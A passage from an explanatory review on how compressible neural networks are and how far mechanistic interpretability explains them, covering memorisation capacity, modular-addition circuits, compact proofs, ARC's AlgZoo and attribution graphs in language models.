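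Qiu and colleagues solve this with a method they call requential coding. It uses two networks, a teacher trained on real data and a student that the receiver will rebuild:

1. The student generates a numbered series of possible training batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The teacher selects one, by a rule that makes the selected batches statistically the same as batches the teacher would have written.
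3. The sender records only the number of the selected batch.
4. The sender and the receiver both train their copies of the student on it, and the process repeats.

The cost of each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions $P$ are from the teacher's predictions $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

For example, suppose the networks are predicting a biased coin. The teacher assigns heads a probability of 90% and the student assigns it 50%. The divergence is $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53 bits per toss. Once the student also assigns 90%, further tosses add almost nothing to the code length. Prequential coding would still add 0.47 bits per toss, because it has to record which way the coin landed.

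Qiu and colleagues applied this to language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. The code took about one bit per weight, and less as the models grew. It gave better generalisation guarantees than 4-bit quantisation would, even if quantisation lost no accuracy. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones needed fewer bits in total. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has learned, as Bushnaq argued.

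These codes describe the student, which only approximates the teacher. They also get longer with every training step, even if the network forgets what it learned earlier. Many models train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so one bit per weight may be too low for them.

### How much a network can memorise

Training on data with no pattern to discover gives lower limits on how far a network can be compressed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of made-up people with randomly chosen attributes. A birth date, for instance, was one of 67,200 equally likely dates, so storing it takes about 16 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight after seeing it 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which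 they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random text instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times 11=704$ bits. They calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the trained model's predictions, and counted the reduction from 704 bits as memorised. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, which is 3.65 bits per weight, or the equivalent of about 35,700 complete sequences.

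The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the file size therefore increased the amount they stored by only 9%. These figures are lower limits on capacity, since better-trained models might store more.

The number of bits a network can store per weight varies between experiments. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 bits per weight in a small add-on to a language model, and Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.785 in small transformers that memorised random answers. Still, capacity grows steadily enough with size that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many weights a model has from the facts it has stored.

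Memory tests can reveal damage that ordinary benchmarks miss. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models to 8 bits per weight, the models lost no capacity, but at 4 bits the knowledge they could store fell from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Quantisation has improved since then, but rounding to 4 bits may seem to do little damage partly because common benchmarks don't require a model to hold nearly as many facts as it can.

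A memory score can also exaggerate the damage from compression. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models whose main weights could only be −1, 0 or 1. By their measure, a model with 25 million of these weights stored only 9% as much as a 16-bit model, but its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was 1.58 times as high. The low score came from unstable training rather than a lack of space, since the score rose and then collapsed, and a model given fewer people to learn about stored 49% as much.

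In the collapsed models examined closely, all the extra error was in the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. They predicted names and other facts as well as before. The score adds up the errors on all of a person's attributes, so very bad guesses about the month can offset accurate predictions of everything else.

Capacity is how much a network can store, which may differ from how much it stores after training on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues found that once the training text exceeded what a model could memorise, the model stored less about individual passages and began to learn patterns they share.

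Song and Ye offer some direct evidence that networks learn something shorter than their training data. They trained networks to do division modulo 113. The training set had 6,328 answers, which take about 43,300 bits to store. At 0.785 bits per weight, a network would need about 55,000 weights to memorise them. Networks with slightly fewer weights got nearly all the answers right, including ones they had not trained on. The margin was small, but the result supports Bushnaq's claim for this task.

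### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. It measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings, around a trained network, whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly as

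$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

For example, if a network has two weights and the extra loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the extra loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't affect the loss. The acceptable settings then form a strip with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If we make $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks to a hundredth of its area, and it takes 6.6 more bits to specify a point inside it. The strip shrinks to a tenth of its width, which takes 3.3 more bits.

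Urdshals and colleagues connect this to description length by proving that there is a two-part code for $n$ examples that exceeds the ideal length by only about $\lambda\log n$. If every weight mattered independently, $\lambda$ would be half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much lower. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true source of the data exactly.

They also derive a rough formula for quantisation. If a network has $d$ weights, the bits needed per weight are about

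$$b=\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

To test this, they took Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training, and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large range of training stages, the number of levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2=0.98$, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the formula predicts a linear relationship for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, so the result supports the general trend more than the exact formula.

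The coefficient increased during training, so the models became harder to compress. For large models, the estimates depend on technical settings and probably differ from the true values. They are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't yet give a reliable compression limit in bits.

### From bits to lines of code

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that takes up 32 gigabytes. At their figure of 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise $8\text{ billion}\times 3.6=28.8$ billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The table compares this with other sizes and with a program of 10,000 lines, which a patient person could read. I calculated the program's size using 40 characters per line and one byte per character.

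| Description | Bits per weight | Size | Equivalent in lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 32 | 32 GB | 800 million |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4 | 4 GB | 100 million |
| Memory full of random data | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 90 million |
| Requential code | about 1 | 1 GB | 25 million |
| Readable program | 0.0004 | 400 KB | 10,000 |

Reading 90 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take nearly three years. Even the shortest code in the table is 2,500 times as long as the readable program. Both the 3.6 figure and the requential figure could be inaccurate for this model. The first comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and the second from models trained on much less text per weight.

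The compressed files aren't any easier to understand either. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the network still has the same matrices and multiplications, and the trace for each input is as long as before. The requential code is even harder to understand, because it contains only the index numbers of the selected batches, and we have to repeat the training before we can run the network.

A long total can still include a short procedure, as with the phone book. If 99.9% of a full 3.6-gigabyte memory were facts, the remaining 3.6 megabytes would be equivalent to 90,000 lines, which a team could read. If only half were facts, the rest would be far too long to read. So we need to know how much of the total is stored facts and how much is the procedure that uses them.

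### Separating recitation from reasoning

Lotfi and colleagues found that compressing models further degraded their ability to recall memorised facts faster than their ability to recognise patterns.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text directly. They reasoned that a memorised passage depends on directions in the weights that matter for few other texts, whereas a general skill depends on directions that matter for many. Small changes along the shared directions therefore affect the loss more when it is averaged over a lot of text. In three layers of OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, they kept the directions with the largest average effect and removed the rest. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

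| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data word for word, and afterward it recited 3.4%. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of a weight matrix without using the loss, reduced recitation to 3.0%, so the drop doesn't depend on this particular way of choosing directions. The edited matrices are the same size as the originals, so we can't tell from their size how many bits the general skills need.

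*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks memorisation during training by splitting each change in the loss exactly into contributions from individual training examples and weights. Researchers can use this to find the weights that store a passage and see whether later training strengthens or weakens the memory.

In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, the edit harmed factual recall and arithmetic less than recitation but more than logic. Accuracy hardly fell on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on rare ones, such as the head of a company. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model set out every step correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. The model may have memorised sums as if they were facts, or it may calculate them with a precise procedure that few other tasks use. The edit would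 damage either one, so we can't tell from the lost accuracy which the model uses.

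## Small networks trained on arithmetic and sequence tasks

It is often hard to tell whether a language model that gets a sum right memorised it or calculated it. It is easier with a small network that does only one kind of sum, because researchers can often run the network on every possible input and compare a proposed explanation with all of its weights.

The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. With $p=12$, for example, 9 plus 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

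### Adding numbers by adding angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers trained on modular addition. They wanted to understand grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. As McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the weights and activations contained wave patterns with three to eight different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues worked out that the networks place numbers on circles. For each frequency $k$, the procedure is:

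1. Place $a$ and $b$ on a circle at the angles $2\pi ka/p$ and $2\pi kb/p$.
2. Add the two angles.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by how close its own angle is to the total.

The network adds up the scores for all its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Let $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=6$. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of the number 2. The network holds only the sines and cosines of these angles, so it has to multiply to add them:

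$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$$

Here that gives $(-0.90)(0.62)-(0.43)(-0.78)\approx-0.22$, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The table shows the score of each answer.

| $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
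| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest, but only by 0.38 over its neighbours 1 and 3. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, and using all three frequencies increases it to 3.50. A network that calculates its waves slightly wrong is therefore much less likely to pick the wrong answer if it uses several frequencies.

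### Averaging instead of adding

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second procedure in the same year. They fixed the attention in some of their networks so that both inputs counted equally. These networks average the two points on the circle without multiplying them. Zhong and colleagues named the new procedure the pizza and the old one the clock.

The average of the points for 3 and 6 is at 231.4 degrees, half of 462.9. The network's hidden layer, a set of ReLU neurons between the attention step and the output, then doubles that angle, and the scoring works as before. But if the two points are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre of the circle and all the scores shrink:

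$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

For 3 and 6, the extra factor is 0.22 at frequency 1, 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3, so the other frequencies make up for the weak one. The two procedures give the same answers, but the clock has no such factor, so we should be able to tell them apart by checking whether the scores depend on the difference between the inputs.

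Fitting formulas to a network's scores without examining its neurons can identify the wrong procedure. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network with fixed attention trained on addition modulo $p=59$. The pizza formula fitted its scores fairly well ($R^2=0.86$), but the clock formula fitted them better (0.98), even though the network uses the pizza procedure plus a correction. Most of the hidden neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score when the two points are nearly opposite, where the pizza procedure works poorly. This correction makes the scores resemble those of the clock procedure.

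### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Zhong and colleagues also found both the clock and pizza algorithms in one network, which suggested that networks have no single algorithm for modular addition. McCracken and colleagues argue that they do have one at a more abstract level.

The Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets. This works because 91 is 7 times 13, so it can't work for 59, which is prime.

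But a wave can narrow down the answer even if its frequency doesn't divide $p$. In the table for $p=7$, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3. Frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Any two of these sets have only the number 2 in common. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. Their algorithm, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, picks a few frequencies at random, uses each to give higher scores to the numbers in one approximate coset, and chooses the answer with the highest total score.

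They also prove that few frequencies are needed. For the right answer to lead every other by more than $\delta$ per frequency, with probability at least $\rho$, it is enough that the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, that means 5 frequencies for $p=59$ and 9 for $p=5{,}900$. The trained clocks, pizzas and ordinary layered networks showed this slow growth. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable layer for encoding the inputs are an exception. They learn about $p/2$ frequencies, or 29 for $p=59$, and McCracken and colleagues can't explain why.

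McCracken and colleagues' other main theorem, that neurons respond to approximate cosets, is weaker evidence, because they defined approximate cosets in a way that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies. Whether real neurons are wave-shaped matters more. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks with up to four layers, the networks still got every answer right over a large range of training settings. For $p=66$, networks also preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, as one would expect if they were approximating the Chinese remainder theorem.

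McCracken and colleagues place this common structure at Marr's computational level, but it belongs at the algorithmic level because it restricts how the networks compute their answers. The computational level covers only what they compute, and nobody doubted that they all do modular addition. A network could compute the same function without using any frequencies, either by storing all 3,481 answers for $p=59$ in a table or by adding the inputs and subtracting 59 whenever the total is 59 or more. The approximate theorem rules out both methods. In Seiller's ordering by detail, it is a general algorithm, and the clock and the pizza are more specific versions of it.

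The agreement between networks therefore covers only part of the algorithm. It doesn't extend to how a network combines its two inputs, which one would need to know to predict which input pairs produce weak scores.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to judge whether one explanation of a network is better than another. The method uses each explanation to prove, from the network's weights, that the network's accuracy is at least some number. It then scores the proof on length, measured by the computation the proof takes, and on tightness, which is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

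It is easy to make a proof about a network's accuracy either tight or short, but hard to make it both. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight proof that is extremely long, while "the accuracy is at least 0%" is trivial to prove. A proof that is both short and tight requires some knowledge of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this test applies to explanations found by any method.

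Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention step and no hidden layer. It attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a single 63 still outweighs three 62s. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted a part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

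They turned this explanation into proofs that used more or less of it. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also summarise the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. Because order hardly matters, it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The third proof is even shorter but loses a lot of accuracy, and without one of its techniques the bound falls to 34.9%.

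Gross and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out ten small effects, each of which can change a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. With more components, the worst case soon becomes large enough to make the bound useless. So a weak bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove that the omitted effects mostly cancel.

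### The hidden layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues applied this standard to the pizza procedure. Zhong and colleagues had run the hidden layer on every pair of inputs to show that it doubles an angle, so their explanation of that step was no shorter than a table of results.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, each of the 512 hidden neurons has a preferred angle, which is the angle of the averaged point at which it responds most strongly. A neuron with a preferred angle of 40 degrees gives the most support to answers at 80 degrees. Neurons with preferred angles near the averaged point's angle respond most, so their combined support is centred on twice that angle.

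To see why the total comes out right, let $s$ be the angle of the averaged point, $\gamma$ the angle of a possible answer, and $\phi$ a neuron's preferred angle. With infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons would become an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s-\phi)]\,\cos(\gamma-2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(\gamma-2s)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\gamma=2s$, so the layer has doubled the angle. A real network has finitely many neurons, and each contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. For the correct answer, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons, with one at the peak of the curve, give an estimate of 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693.

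This greatly reduces the computation needed to check the hidden layer. Running every input takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of weights. With 3,481 pairs and a 512-by-128 matrix, that is about 228 million operations, ignoring constant factors. To use the integral, we only need to read the weights and check how evenly the neurons' angles are spaced, which takes time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000 operations.

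The proof guarantees that the rectangles are wrong by at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, but the true error is only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps and overlaps between the rectangles, which partly cancel in ways they can't yet calculate efficiently.

The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had hidden neurons that each had the same main frequency going in as coming out. In 78 of those 100, the output angles were close to twice the input angles at all the main frequencies. The integral describes what training usually produces in this architecture, but the irregular networks need a separate explanation.

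### AlgZoo and mechanistic estimates

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which wants to predict rare, dangerous behaviour in AI systems from their weights, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that are hard to analyse in this way. It contains transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, in four families that each learned a different simple task. The center has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

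The center treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, meaning one deduced from the network's structure instead of from its results on sample inputs. If a network chooses between ten positions, "10% accuracy" is a very crude mechanistic estimate. Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but the usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for a single neuron.

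A mechanistic estimate doesn't have to be a guarantee, so it can treat small unexplained effects as unrelated and expect them to cancel. This avoids the worst-case assumptions that weaken compact proofs. The center compares the accuracy of its estimates with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, which adds the bits of coincidence an explanation relies on to the bits that remain unexplained. The center counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

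The smallest example has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second largest is just the smaller one. A handmade version of this network updates its two hidden neurons with each new input $x$:

$$h_1'=\max\{0,\,-h_1+h_2+x\},\qquad h_2'=\max\{0,\,h_1-h_2-x\}$$

Both neurons start at 0. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first input, and 2 and 0 after the second. The final values are how far the second input exceeds the first and how far the first exceeds the second, as in the six-weight network that finds the distance between two numbers. The output layer subtracts one value from the other to determine which input was smaller.

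The trained version does nearly the same. The center checked each of the few flat pieces that make up its output. Checking the signs and sizes of weights accounted for 14 bits of surprise, and comparing coefficients in four of the pieces added 4 more. In the last two pieces, a pair of coefficients had to match to within one part in 2,048, which added 22 bits. The total, 40 bits, is plausibly about as much optimisation as the training needed. From the size of the mismatch, the center deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach that precision.

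| Weights | Numbers read | Accuracy | Explanation | Best handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial | 99% |

For the network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of pieces to check, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. Checking each piece is infeasible for the network with 432 weights because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps.

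They did find some recognisable parts in the network. Two of its 16 hidden neurons, $m$ and $n$, add up to the largest number so far. At each step $m$ becomes the previous sum $m+n$, and $n$ becomes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. On the inputs 4, 9 and 7, the pair holds (0, 4), then (4, 5), then (9, 0), and the sums are 4, 9 and 9. Another neuron holds the largest number so far minus the latest input. Two more do the same but leave out one recent input when finding the largest. If the 9 is left out of this list, the largest remaining number is 7, which is the second largest in the full list.

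The other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match most of them to anything in their handmade network, which has 22 hidden neurons. The patterns they found are also approximate, and they couldn't work out how the errors add up. So they have no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and they have challenged others to produce one that matches sampling.

Some readers tried to explain the network in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. One found that deleting almost any neuron badly damages the network, and that setting all the inputs to zero except the two largest makes it 100% accurate. In this reader's account, the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the output layer turns the angle into a position. A small additional shift indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

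Another participant asked for an estimate of the accuracy, which would have to come from the weights instead of observed correlations. The reader replaced the network with linear maps, a different one for each ordered pair of positions. This didn't produce the estimate, and ten positions make 90 ordered pairs, so the result is closer to a list of cases than to an algorithm.

### Better estimates for random networks

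In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for larger networks, still with random weights, that predicts a network's average output without running it. The method follows how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

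This resembles the comparison with a gas that Lillicrap and Kording reject for trained networks. When the weights are random, the neurons are statistically alike, so a few statistics are enough to predict average behaviour. After training, the neurons are no longer statistically alike, and specific combinations of them can matter a great deal. The Alignment Research Center says its method would need "advice" about which combinations to track.

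The center hopes such advice always exists. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, introduced the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. The technical paper behind the May result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), extends the conjecture from sampling to any method of estimation, as long as the mechanistic method can use the record of how training chose the weights. Even if the conjecture is true, networks might not have algorithms a person could read. The center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

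For now, the center is running a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, to improve the estimates for random networks. According to the contest page, doing the same for trained networks is "remarkably hard".

### Tasks with a known short solution

Modular addition shows that a trained network can have a short algorithmic description even though nobody programmed the algorithm into it. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the hidden layer alone has about 131,000 weights. The training data contained about 2,785 answers, which take about 16,400 bits to list. The clock formula with the network's four main frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22) fits on one line and, like the network, gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. This is an example of Bushnaq's stronger claim that a network's computation can have a description shorter than its training data.

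But the task guaranteed part of this result. Any network that gets every sum right computes "$a+b$, modulo 59", which is even shorter than the clock formula. Researchers discovered that the steps inside the network also have a short description. Mathematicians had long used waves to study remainders, so researchers could use existing theory to interpret the patterns in the weights.

Researchers tend to choose such tasks because they already know a short solution. Nobody knows a short solution for recognising a cat or continuing a newspaper article, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about tasks like those. They could accept everything in this section and still expect a network that recognises objects or continues text to have no short description.

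Knowing how to solve a task doesn't guarantee an explanation of how a network does it either. A person can find the second-largest number in a list by reading it once and keeping track of the two largest numbers and their positions, a procedure that takes a few lines of code. The network with 432 weights can't be doing exactly this, because it is wrong 4.7% of the time. It may use a short method that nobody has recognised, or a patchwork of approximations with no description much shorter than the weights.

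The Alignment Research Center argues that fully understanding its networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That seems right if "fully" means accounting for nearly every error. But the failure so far is weak evidence that large networks lack short descriptions, because it is hard to describe a tiny network in less space than its weights take up. At 16 bits each, 432 weights occupy 864 bytes, about as much as 150 words of English. A one-page explanation would be longer than that network, but even a whole book would be far shorter than a model with billions of weights.

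## How much of a large language model has an algorithmic explanation

Researchers have found algorithmic explanations for some of what large language models do, but not for any whole model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

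Other studies report the share of outputs that an explanation reproduces, or the share of neurons that fit a pattern. These percentages measure different things, so we can't combine them into one figure for how much of a model people understand.

### Features and replacement models

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, often as directions in activation space. Circuits can then consist of features instead of neurons.

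In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found features by training a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for part of the network. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The replacement model keeps the attention steps but replaces the neurons with millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is computed from the network's values at one layer. If the result exceeds a threshold, the feature contributes to the output of that layer's block and every later one.

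If $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the original neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the output of the features, training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\text{a penalty for active features}$$

Without the penalty, thousands of features could be active at once, and the replacement would be no easier to understand than the neurons. The table shows the largest replacements for two models. A perfect copy would have an error of 0%.

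| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

These errors build up from layer to layer. When features replaced all its neurons, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

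To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as "error nodes" and fix the attention at its original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of these corrections. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so the useful measure is how much the output depends on them.

Suppose 90% of the influence on the output comes from one feature and 10% from an error node, and 70% of the influence on that feature comes from the words of the prompt and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, which here is $0.9\times0.7=63\%$. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's importance. Here it is $(1\times0.9+0.9\times0.7)/1.9$, or about 0.81.

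On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports similar averages of 0.53 and 0.83 for simplified circuits on two prompts about capital cities.

A replacement model can score well and still work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed some features and compared how the two models responded. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers.

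The design of the replacement model can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version whose features each affect only one layer had a chain of seven steps, in which features for the city repeatedly activated one another. A version whose features write to many layers reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but it misdescribes the algorithm if the original model really uses the chain.

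### A graph for each prompt

An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how much each one contributed to the others and to the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

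Lindsey and colleagues tested the route by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is a kind of interchange intervention, and the result supports the claim that the model identifies the state before the capital.

Researchers also found signs of planning in rhyming poems. Before starting the second line, the model activated features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit", and changing those features changed the ending. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

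The estimate of a quarter is informal. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether an explanation was satisfying, so the estimate doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

Some of the failures occur because the method takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important step of finding the word that followed "Aunt" last time. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

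In other cases the features themselves are missing. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

Attribution graphs are also large, and shrinking them loses information. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced the score to 0.58.

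Each attribution graph, like a trace, covers only one prompt, whereas an algorithm should cover many. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate strengths for the connections between features that are the same for every prompt, but most of these strengths are hard to interpret. For example, two features that are never active together can have a strong connection with no effect. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

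### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a good test because researchers can try every sum in a range and already know several algorithms for it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different sum, and kept the parts that affected the answer most. In Llama 3 8B, the resulting circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score given to the right answer. About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough in each of the layers that produce the answer.

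They then checked which arithmetic problems activated each neuron. One neuron was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to simple properties of the problem, such as the first number being even. For each arithmetic operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one such pattern.

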